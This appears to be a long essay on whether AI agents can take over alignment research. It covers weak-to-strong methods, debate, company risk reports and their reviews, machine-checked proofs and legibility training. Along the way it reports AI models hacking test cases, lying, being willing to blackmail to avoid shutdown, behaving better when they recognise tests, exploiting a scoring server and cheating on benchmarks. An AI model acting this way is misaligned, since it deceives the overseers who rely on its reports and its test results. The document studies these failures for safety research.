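Human science has made enormous progress despite its many errors and shared assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues attribute this largely to iteration, in which researchers propose ideas, others build on them, and the bad ones eventually fail. Iteration works better in physics than in psychology because physics experiments are more often decisive. The fifth premise is that iteration could fail in alignment, because developers might discover that an assessment was wrong only after deploying a dangerous AI.

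Leike answers that developers have been learning from their mistakes so far. He was nervous in early 2025, when models trained with much more reinforcement learning showed worrying behaviour. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often hacked its test cases, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most of the models were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Over the following months, Anthropic's audits found that each new generation of Claude was better aligned, and models from OpenAI and Google improved too. Anthropic used simple measures to stop behaviour like the blackmail, adding some training examples, some reinforcement-learning prompts and synthetic data for reward modelling. Leike says the problem fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

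These improvements might partly reflect models recognising the audits and behaving better during them. Leike says Anthropic estimated this effect from the models' internal activations and considers it minor. Anthropic also removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, and the final model was less aware and less misaligned.

Leike published this in January 2026. By September, Cotra was writing about a recent wave of misalignment incidents, after which OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. This could be evidence for either side. The companies noticed the problems and responded, as Leike would expect, but their earlier progress had not prevented the incidents.

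Leike also thinks that people may never need to align a superintelligence themselves. They would only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They could understand the model's work because it would be at a human level and in their own field. If people could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, the model could too. He expects the change to be gradual enough for safeguards to improve along with the models.

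This makes the problem smaller, but trusting a model more than oneself requires an overall safety assessment of that model. Models also don't reach human level at everything at once, so an agent could produce experiments much faster than people can review them while still being bad at judging which ones matter.

Leike acknowledges that Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He expects that once people can no longer understand what models do, alignment work will mean raising a score that nobody can inspect or entirely rely on. He hopes that agents can make up for poor research taste by trying many ideas, filtering the results and replicating the most interesting ones. He also says researchers spend very little of their time on decisions that involve taste. But those decisions can determine the value of all the work that follows, and the April team's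 choice of PGR shaped 800 hours of agents' work.

A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* shares Leike's hope that AI will speed up alignment research in the near term but sees three problems with the transition. The first is that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research, the field would lose much of that protection. Replicating a result many times with the same model would show whether it depended on a lucky random seed, but every replication might repeat the same error of judgement.

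The reader also argues that fuzzy judgements are not a separate part of research that people could keep for themselves. An agent writing code has to decide how to organise it, what to plot and which patterns are worth mentioning. Even tasks that look clear-cut involve these small decisions, and there are too many for people to check them all. This seems the most serious of the three problems for Leike's plan, because his safeguards work best if people know where the difficult judgements are.

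The third objection concerns how models learn good judgement. People who write proofs usually explain them, so models have many human examples that pair a correct proof with a clear explanation. As models move beyond what people can do, there will be fewer such examples, and developers will depend more on people's preferences, which are a less reliable guide. This prediction is harder to assess than the other two objections.

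### Which parts of alignment work can agents do?

The disagreement is partly about which work people expect agents to do. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides such work into three types that he thinks people should track separately.

| Type | What it involves | Example from the 2026 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | Designing and running experiments once the aim is clear | Agents searching for methods with a higher PGR |
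| Conceptual research | Working out what to aim for and how to measure it | People deciding that PGR is a useful stand-in for supervising a superhuman AI |
| Direct alignment work | Making a particular AI more aligned | Sonnet 5 choosing training data for the Opus 4.8 checkpoint |

The examples are not Cotton-Barratt's, but they fit his definitions. He counts benchmark design as conceptual work, although it is often the hardest part of an experiment, so what he calls empirical research is easier to automate. He doesn't consider speeding it up a priority, since it needs mostly the same skills as research on making AI more capable, which companies are already trying to automate. He would rather people work out which numbers the agents should try to improve.

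Conceptual research is harder to automate because it lacks a reliable signal of progress. Cotton-Barratt suggests collecting better training data, extracting more information from past conceptual work and building benchmarks for such work. He thinks this is probably worth doing, though somewhat risky because the same abilities could contribute to dangerous technologies.

Direct alignment work includes auditing training data and monitoring a model during training. In the most ambitious version of this work, an AI that already cared about being aligned would reflect on each change to itself instead of letting training push it blindly towards a target. It could then apply all its intelligence to the problem. But developers would first have to be confident that it cared enough and was honest enough with itself, which is again a judgement about its safety.

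Most of the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues are conceptual in this sense. If people did that work themselves, they could hand a lot of experimental work to agents with less risk. However, Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the types blur into one another. The response to Leike suggests that this is because even an agent that only runs experiments makes many small decisions about what counts as a good measurement.

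### Learning from easier tasks

If agents take on hard-to-supervise work, developers will need a way to train them for it. One option is to train them on similar tasks that people can score and hope that the skill carries over. For example, developers could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which are already known, and hope it can then design a test that reveals whether a new model is honest.

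Predicting the results of existing honesty tests looks similar to designing a new test, and training on prediction might give the agent a good understanding of why models lie. But the agent learns only how models behave in the existing tests. If those tests don't measure honesty well, the agent could become excellent at predicting their results and still design a bad test. Developers would struggle to find out, since they chose the easier task of prediction because they couldn't score test design.

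Bowkis and colleagues argue that models' skill at writing does not show that this kind of transfer is already happening. Good writing has no exact definition, but it is easy to supervise because people can tell when prose is good, and developers can train on their preferences directly. Success at writing is therefore little evidence of how models will perform on tasks where people's preferences are systematically wrong.

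A more specific way to use easier tasks would be to train judges of fuzzy work with better weak-to-strong methods. This was part of the reason for the April experiment. Anthropic's example of fuzzy work is planning a research project. People would label some research plans as good or bad, making some mistakes. A strong model would train on those labels using the new methods and, if all went well, become a better judge than the people who labeled the plans. Developers could then use its verdicts to train research agents.

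How well this works would depend on the kind of mistakes people make. A strong model may be very good at predicting human errors, which Burns and colleagues acknowledged as a weakness of the weak-to-strong analogy. The model might then copy the systematic errors that make these tasks hard to supervise.

The April agents' methods also transferred unevenly from chat to coding, and planning research is much further from judging chat replies than coding is.

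Bowkis and colleagues recommend using tasks that experts find easy to judge and other people find hard as a stand-in for hard-to-supervise work. Researchers could test the plan on such tasks by having non-experts label examples, training a strong model on those labels, and having experts score the resulting judge. Researchers could also use research that people finished after the model's training data ends, so that the outcome is known but the model hasn't seen it. A good result on either test would be encouraging, but neither test could reveal a blind spot that the experts share.

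### Debate and decomposition

Another option is to make the difficult task easier to judge. Bowkis and colleagues first mention modest improvements, such as choosing and training reviewers carefully, or requiring agents to point out their most important decisions. Reviewers could also use the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Bowkis and colleagues expect these measures to be insufficient, because human judgement has limits that better procedures can't remove.

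More ambitious proposals break a large question into smaller ones. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and attack each other's reasoning until they reach a point that a person can check. Suppose one system says that an experiment shows a model is honest, and the other replies that the test questions were in the model's training data. The person judging the debate then only has to check whether the training data contained those questions, rather than assess the whole experiment. In iterated amplification, a person splits a question into parts, gives them to copies of a model and combines the answers. A new model is then trained to reproduce the combined result. Recursive reward modelling uses AI assistants trained on easier tasks to help people judge harder ones.

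These methods help if the smaller questions are easier. Some will still require judgement, such as how far the results of an experiment on a deliberately faulty model apply to a new, more capable one. Experts may disagree on the answer, and a mistake on an important question could undermine the whole assessment. Decomposition can still be worthwhile, since a person may judge several moderately difficult questions better than one very difficult one. Bowkis and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how often this is true of alignment research.

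The answers then have to be combined. In debate, this is straightforward because the argument is deductive. If every step is true and the logic is valid, the conclusion is true, and one false step defeats the argument. A safety assessment combines probabilities instead. Suppose a conclusion requires five claims to be true, and each has a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is 77% if they are independent, but it can range from 75% to 95% depending on how the claims are related.

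In this example, claims that tend to fail together make the conclusion more likely, because there are fewer separate ways for it to go wrong. In the ten-paper example, a shared weakness made the AI's safety less certain. So a judge who knows only that some claims are correlated, and not how the argument uses them, can't tell whether to be more or less confident. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing forms of debate and decomposition don't handle correlated claims well enough for overall safety assessments.

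Another proposal is to reduce the amount of evidence that people have to combine. An agent would periodically produce a few new pieces of research designed to capture the findings of a large collection. Developers would score this condensed version by how well a separate agent could use it to predict the collection's conclusions. People could then study a few papers closely instead of skimming hundreds. But the score measures faithfulness to the collection, so an error that ran through the original papers would probably survive in the condensed version.

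### A real safety assessment and its reviewers

Companies already combine evidence into judgements about safety, though people still do much of the work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, builds its case on misalignment from a series of claims. One is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general, and unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it:

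- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with deliberately harmful training processes suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training processes behind the current models are somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- It is unlikely given the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment.

"Very unlikely" is a stronger conclusion than any of the four claims supports alone, so it depends on combining them. If the claims rest on separate evidence, the combination could well justify it. But if models can recognise tests and behave better during them, both the alignment assessment and the reassuring record of earlier models could be weaker evidence. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes a review by Claude, which may catch mistakes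 but is hardly an independent opinion on whether Anthropic's models are safe.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these assessments. In March, METR (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough to detect problems in Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the April research agents, because the model might recognise that it was being tested. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research.

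In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they thought the report was far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

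The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it made no redactions. The reviewers say its feedback didn't change their conclusions.

METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had much better access, including extensive non-public data, but covered a different part of the report. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, and found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by July. Even with more data, the reviewers still had to rely on judgement. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't yet make standardised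 safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute.

The October reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Limited ability becomes a weaker reason with each more capable generation, so a plan that relies on agents good enough to take over alignment research will eventually need strong evidence that they are aligned.

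## Correct but not understood: the case of machine-checked mathematics

Mathematicians can now be sure that an AI's result is correct before anyone understands it, because a computer can check every step of a proof, however long it is. In 2026 AI systems produced proofs far too long for a person to read, and mathematicians certified one of the longest within a day. Nobody can check a safety assessment this way, because someone has to judge how strong the evidence is.

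### What a proof assistant checks

A formal proof includes every step, including the many that an ordinary published proof leaves for an expert to fill in. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes it as a proof that has passed an exhaustive check, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Checking so many steps by hand is impractical, so mathematicians use programs called proof assistants.

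Lean is the most popular of these proof assistants. Its kernel, a small program, checks each step of a proof against a fixed set of logical rules. A working kernel will reject any invalid step, even if the person or AI that wrote the proof was careless or dishonest. Lean's users also maintain a shared library, Mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that new proofs can build on.

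The kernel can't tell whether a theorem is the one people wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, zero is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, but nobody could prove it. The opposite mistake, making a statement too easy, is more dangerous because an AI can then give a valid proof of something nobody wanted to know.

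A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which can be a lot of work. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to thousands of pages. The definitions that matter take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The best evidence that the statement was right was that the AI had managed to prove it.

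Readers can also wrongly assume that the Lean code released with a paper proves its main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, implies that the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by not much more than √x. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

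The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. Alpöge generated a written version of more than 250,000 pages but considered it unreadable and didn't publish it. He also acknowledged that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument. Reading the Lean code at one line a second would take about 590 eight-hour days. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker checked the complete proof in 28 minutes.

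The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds. First, the formal statement was correct. Experts had vetted it when it was already in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Second, dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same result. Third, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was the one in Mathlib. Fourth, several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

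Using several checkers matters because a kernel can have bugs. Lean's has had at least one that might have let it accept a false proof. An AI trained to get proofs accepted could conceivably exploit such a bug, much as the April agents exploited their scoring server. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. The checkers also worked from an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered.

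*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate set of checks. One listed every axiom behind the main theorems. Lean lets authors add axioms, so a dishonest author could assume the conclusion instead of proving it. This proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude's involvement matters less here than in the August experiment, where the check was a Claude monitor's opinion. Claude only ran the checking programs, and anyone who distrusts Claude can run them without it.

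On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It also passed Rubinstein's checks, including one that used six different kernels. A more readable edition is longer, at about 300,000 lines.

Mathematicians have been slower to understand the proof. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft guide with help from three companies' AI models. It covers only the original hypothesis, which it derives from one main inequality, and it reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses. It proves none of the thirteen outright. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), an illustrated map of the argument, divides it into 14 components and traces nearly all the difficulty to a single estimate. Within days, mathematicians knew that the hypothesis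 was true and roughly how the proof was organised, but they did not yet have a complete account that a person could read.

Proofs by human mathematicians usually gain acceptance through expert reading instead. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the generalized hypothesis. Masullo had used no AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had studied the draft closely for months and given extensive feedback, but Vakil could still say only that it was looking good so far, and asked others to check it. Machine checking took a day to produce a firm verdict, but it produced very little understanding, whereas the months of expert reading had produced a good deal.

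### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

People came to understand another AI result much faster. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), proposed in 1999, is the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. Computer scientists had used it to argue that many other problems are hard.

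On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted ETH. Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a much smaller factor, the new algorithm takes time:

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

As n grows, log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c. OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute ETH. Anthropic released its own proof soon after.

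By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof written for simplicity rather than the best bound, and Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's to anyone who wanted to understand the result. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) gave another simplification. Experts could simplify this argument quickly, whereas the Riemann proof draws on several large areas of number theory.

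Understanding a result also includes knowing what it is useful for. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version of the algorithm with the best bound tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. No computer could store an input large enough to benefit. The formal statement is correct, but it concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so checking its proof would not reveal this limitation.

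### Does AI mainly find counterexamples?

A single counterexample can refute a general conjecture, and people can often check one by hand. If AI mainly found counterexamples, people could follow most of its results. Bill Gasarch suggested in May 2026 that an AI disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős might be a rare success of this kind.

Later results don't fit that suggestion. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AIs, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which an AI proved rather than refuted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21%, were counterexamples.

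The category is also less clear than it sounds. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, Gasarch (2026) withdrew the earlier suggestion and pointed out that even the Erdős disproof needed infinitely many counterexamples, which is close to proving a general theorem. Similarly, ETH made a claim about every algorithm, so one algorithm was enough to refute it, but showing that the algorithm worked took a substantial proof.

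### The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof left well over a thousand cases for a computer to check, and mathematicians have argued ever since about proofs that nobody can read.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that no mathematician had surveyed the whole argument for the four-color theorem. Accepting it meant trusting that the computer had worked properly, and that trust rested on the kind of evidence used in experimental science. Tymoczko compared this to a community of Martians who start to accept "Simon says" as a proof because Simon, a brilliant mathematician, has such a good record.

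Hales ran into this problem in practice after announcing a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after several years the referees reported that they were 99% certain of it but could not check everything. Hales then led a project to produce a formal proof, which took about 20 work-years and ran to 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines.

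Formal proof answers part of Tymoczko's objection. Simon's colleagues have to take his word, but anyone with a large enough computer can check a Lean proof using a program they trust. The check still depends on hardware and software, though several independent checkers are unlikely to make the same mistake. The other part still stands, since nobody has surveyed the 17 million lines.

### Is understanding the real goal?

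On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners argued that AI companies were pursuing the wrong goal. In their statement, which Tao (2026) posted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

The proxy used to work because famous problems were so hard that solving one almost always took a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the idea until it was fit for a textbook. The medallists worry that AI companies will produce true-or-false answers faster than people can do this work, and that AI's ideas will never become part of mathematics unless people take them up. Their argument resembles the concern about hill-climbing on PGR, except that here the score is perfectly accurate, and the field can still lose new ideas that people understand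 even when every proof is valid.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that understanding is what matters but replies that standards for it change. Already, no one mathematician can fully absorb the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Nguyen expects that groups of people will likewise interpret AI proofs together.

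Human proofs can be hard to understand too. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of a handwritten proof. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. He understood the result only years later, after helping to write a different proof.

The ETH and Riemann results support Nguyen so far, because experts began simplifying and explaining them at once. But those problems are among the most famous in their fields. The medallists' worry applies better to the hundreds of lesser results that AI can now produce in a single release, which nobody may ever be willing to simplify and explain.

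Theoretical computer scientists have started to require some understanding from authors. *Explaining the New Policies* describes experimental rules for STOC 2027, one of the field's main conferences. The STOC committee was concerned that people could now use AI to solve important problems without being able to answer basic questions about their own papers. Authors may submit at most five papers, under their own names, and the organisers post every submission publicly. Authors and reviewers may use AI but should disclose how.

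Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the main ideas. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides, but a human author must appear and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, though they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The video can show whether an author understands the proof, but reviewers must still judge whether the proof is correct. Despite the limit of five papers, STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

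### Why a proof checker can't certify a trained model

A proof checker needs a complete formal statement, and the important claims about trained models don't have one. For the claim that MDL Curriculum has a PGR of 0.68, Lean could check the arithmetic that turns three accuracies into a PGR. In principle, it could also check that a network with given parameters gives specific answers to 1,000 specific questions, because that calculation is finite, though enormous.

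But researchers want to know whether the method helps a student judge which replies people prefer, including replies to questions nobody has asked yet. Nobody can write a complete definition of those questions, or of what makes one reply better than another, so there is no theorem to prove. The same is true of the claim that a model is honest, or that it won't cause harm after deployment.

In mathematics, people can often settle what a statement means and leave a proof of any length to the machine, but much of the difficulty in alignment research is working out what to state. A team could prove that a model scores highly on an honesty test, but someone would still have to judge whether the test measures honesty.

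Researchers can prove theorems about simplified versions of the problem. Blum and Hardt's guarantee for the Ladder, for example, assumes that the test questions are a random sample from the same source as the questions the model will face later. Lean could certify that the guarantee follows from the assumption. But whether the assumption holds for a particular model depends on what its users will ask, which researchers can learn only by collecting evidence.

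## Keeping research understandable to humans

People have to be able to follow the research themselves, because no proof checker can establish whether a training method works for the reason an agent gives. Wen and colleagues expect that rewarding agents only for outcomes will eventually lead to "alien science" that people could no longer follow and that would be "merely hill-climbing". In its summary of the work, Anthropic adds that the ideas might be corrupted in ways people would struggle to notice.

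Understanding a method also makes its failures easier to diagnose. When EM Posterior failed on Claude Sonnet 4, the team could trace the failure to a weak prior because they knew how the method worked. If nobody had understood the method, they would have learned only that it had failed.

People can lose track of research for different reasons. An idea may rest on a concept that no human researcher has. A familiar idea may come with a report so unclear that nobody can tell what the agent did. Or the reports may all be clear but too numerous for anyone to read. Clearer writing wouldn't help someone with 1,601 papers to read, nor would a short summary help a reader who lacks the concept it relies on.

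### How alien is the research so far?

The April agents used familiar signals, such as how a model's loss changes during training or whether its answers are consistent, and familiar mathematics from information theory and probability. Wen and colleagues thought the solutions were quicker to check than to invent. This is the impression of a few specialists, but it fits the five published methods, which all build on recognisable earlier methods.

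However, PGR does not measure whether people can understand a method. If two methods both score 0.9 and people can follow only one of them, the agent has no reason to prefer that one. This may not matter much while simple ideas still raise the score. It would matter more once agents had used up those ideas. It would also matter more if developers trained agents directly on their PGRs, because the training would not reward clear reasoning or writing.

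Both experiments tracked the complexity of the agents' methods, which is the closest they came to measuring whether humans could understand them. In April, Wen and colleagues counted the lines in each method's code and in a shorter outline of it, and had Claude rate how complex the code was. Complexity rose with PGR at first, then levelled off while PGR kept rising, so the agents were not simply adding more techniques.

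In August, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 read the short paper that came with each method and rate the method's complexity from 1 to 100. A rating of 15 or less meant a single standard training step, 36 to 60 meant two or three stacked pieces, and anything above 80 meant at least six pieces interacting over several stages. Complexity rose during the runs for all ten alignment failures.

Scores also rose during the runs, so complexity may look more useful than it was. Suppose two early methods have complexity ratings of 30 and 40 and scores of 12 and 10, while two late methods have ratings of 60 and 70 and scores of 22 and 20. Across all four, complexity and score rise together, but at each stage the simpler method scores higher. A pattern like this would explain why the link weakened or reversed among August methods from the same stage, and agents might be able to simplify many of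 their methods with little loss in score.

These ratings mostly reflect how many parts a method has, which is a poor guide to whether people can understand it. The April method that combines contrast-consistent search with an evolution strategy has many parts, but a reader can look up each one. A one-line rule based on an unknown concept would be much more alien, yet it would get a low rating. Claude also assigned the ratings, and it may not find the same things confusing as a human reader would.

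Unclear reports are already a problem. Arcadia Impact's team finds that its agents' language seems to become incomprehensible during every run, including the most successful one, on hidden behaviours. One title from late in that run includes the words "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution".

The title seems to describe a standard experiment, in which researchers test two ingredients separately, together and not at all. This result apparently filled in the last of the four combinations. But "keying" and "meta" are the agents' own shorthand. Human research groups develop private shorthand too, though usually over months instead of hours. The August agents began each attempt in a fresh session with a file of notes, which may have limited the growth of shorthand, but nobody has compared the two arrangements.

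Arcadia's runs also produce so many findings that researchers tend to have an AI search the records. The team suspects that people then look for what they already expect to find. One researcher had dismissed the repeat of the essay task as score-chasing, but questioning the agents showed that some of the work was real.

Reading an agent's reasoning may also become less informative, since the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

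### Training models to write solutions people can check

Wen and colleagues suggest adding legibility training to research agents. Two of them, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, had already worked on such training at OpenAI. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a strong model to write solutions to school maths problems that a much smaller model could check. They hoped this would also make the solutions easier for people to check.

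They first rewarded a model only for correct answers, without such training. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate. This directly supports Wen and colleagues' prediction, although the task was school mathematics and the ideas were not new.

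The remedy is a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a verifier, which estimates whether each one is correct. The prover plays two roles. In its helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its sneaky role it should write wrong solutions that convince the verifier. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier trains on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, learning to score the correct ones higher.
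2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning against that verifier, in both roles.

The next round restarts both models from their starting points, but adds the latest prover's solutions to the verifier's training data. The verifier therefore trains on the tricks that fooled its predecessor, and the sneaky prover has to find subtler ones.

The reward that worked best depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem:

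reward = V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution suits the role
reward = −V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution does not suit the role
reward = −1 if V′ ≤ 0

Suppose the prover is in its helpful role and the average score is 0.5. Its reward is 1.5 for a correct solution that scores 2, and -1.5 for a wrong solution with the same score. For a correct solution that scores only 0.3, its reward is -1 because it failed to make the solution convincing.

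Over successive rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they could check these solutions as well as the starting model's, and far more of them were correct. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

The extra clarity reduced accuracy, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model from the original game was 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

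The training also depends on the gap in computing power between prover and verifier. It worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's power. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. When it had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's power, training became unstable and produced weak, unclear provers. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poor settings as the cause of this instability, but they suspect that some verifiers are too weak to check the work. If so, legibility training may stop helping once research agents are far enough ahead of the people reading their work.

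Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. The solver trains only for correct answers, and the translator rewrites its solutions in a form that a verifier can check. On school maths problems, the solver got 57.0% right alone and 56.9% with the translator. Their version of the original game reached only 22.3%, perhaps partly because its prover could not reason privately before writing its solution. These results show that accuracy can be preserved, but Kim and Lee did not test whether the translations help people.

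The translator is also only required to keep the solver's final answer, so it could write a clean derivation that has little to do with how the solver found it. This is harmless in mathematics, where a valid derivation proves the result, but it would be a serious problem for a training method, because a plausible explanation of why the method works isn't proof.

For research agents, PGR could supply the correct answers the game needs. An agent would write a paper about a method, and a weaker model would read it and predict whether the method beats a known baseline. In its sneaky role, the agent would write convincing papers about methods that fail. Testing 10,000 methods at 30 minutes each would take 5,000 GPU-hours, about a third of what each of the larger August experiments used. But this works only for research whose results can be scored, and Kirchner and colleagues leave problems without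 known answers to future work.

### Written papers, condensed research and new concepts

The short papers in the August experiment are a simpler remedy for unclear reports. Each paper explains in ordinary research language why the failure arises and why the method should correct it. It then states the training objective as an equation, describes how the agent built the data, and lists the main settings.

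For example, one paper on sycophancy argues that showing a model good answers to copy doesn't make its own sycophantic answers less likely. The method therefore trains the model on pairs of answers, one that keeps the original position when a user objects and one that gives in. A researcher can understand this reasoning, disagree with it or think of an experiment to test it without reading the code.

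The papers may still be less useful to people than they look. Only AI models examined every paper, comparing it with the code and rating its complexity. To test the papers' usefulness directly, researchers could read some of them and predict how the results would change if the agent removed part of the method. If they did no better than colleagues who had seen only the titles, the papers would not explain much.

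Papers also don't reduce the amount of reading, but the condensed research that Bowkis and colleagues propose would. Suppose an agent tests a condensed version by answering 100 questions about the collection's conclusions. It answers 60 correctly with no papers, 90 with the full collection and 84 with the condensed version. The full collection adds 30 correct answers and the condensed version adds 24, so the condensed version keeps 80% of the useful information.

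A condensed version could score highly and still omit something important. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 2.4% of the August methods, so a version that left out cheating would still lead to the right conclusion about the other 97.6%. The score would therefore have to give extra weight to rare findings that affect safety. The agent making the predictions might also understand shorthand too dense for any person to read, so people should take the same test.

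Papers and summaries don't help much if readers lack the concepts needed to understand them. The best-known attempt to teach people new concepts from an AI is *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, which Lisa Schut and colleagues first circulated in 2023. They searched the internal activations of the chess program AlphaZero for patterns that might represent concepts, then kept those that were uncommon in human games and that another neural network could learn from example positions.

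Four chess grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and tried new puzzles. All four did better the second time. Four players are too few to tell whether they improved by learning from AlphaZero or through ordinary practice, but the result suggests that experts can learn some unfamiliar ideas from examples, even when nobody can put those ideas into words.

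Chess is a favourable case because the players were already very experienced and each puzzle took little time. Research agents could supply similar puzzles in which people see two methods and guess which scored higher. The August leaderboards contain enough results to try this. However, researchers might learn which methods do well on those benchmarks without learning why.

### When a convincing explanation is wrong

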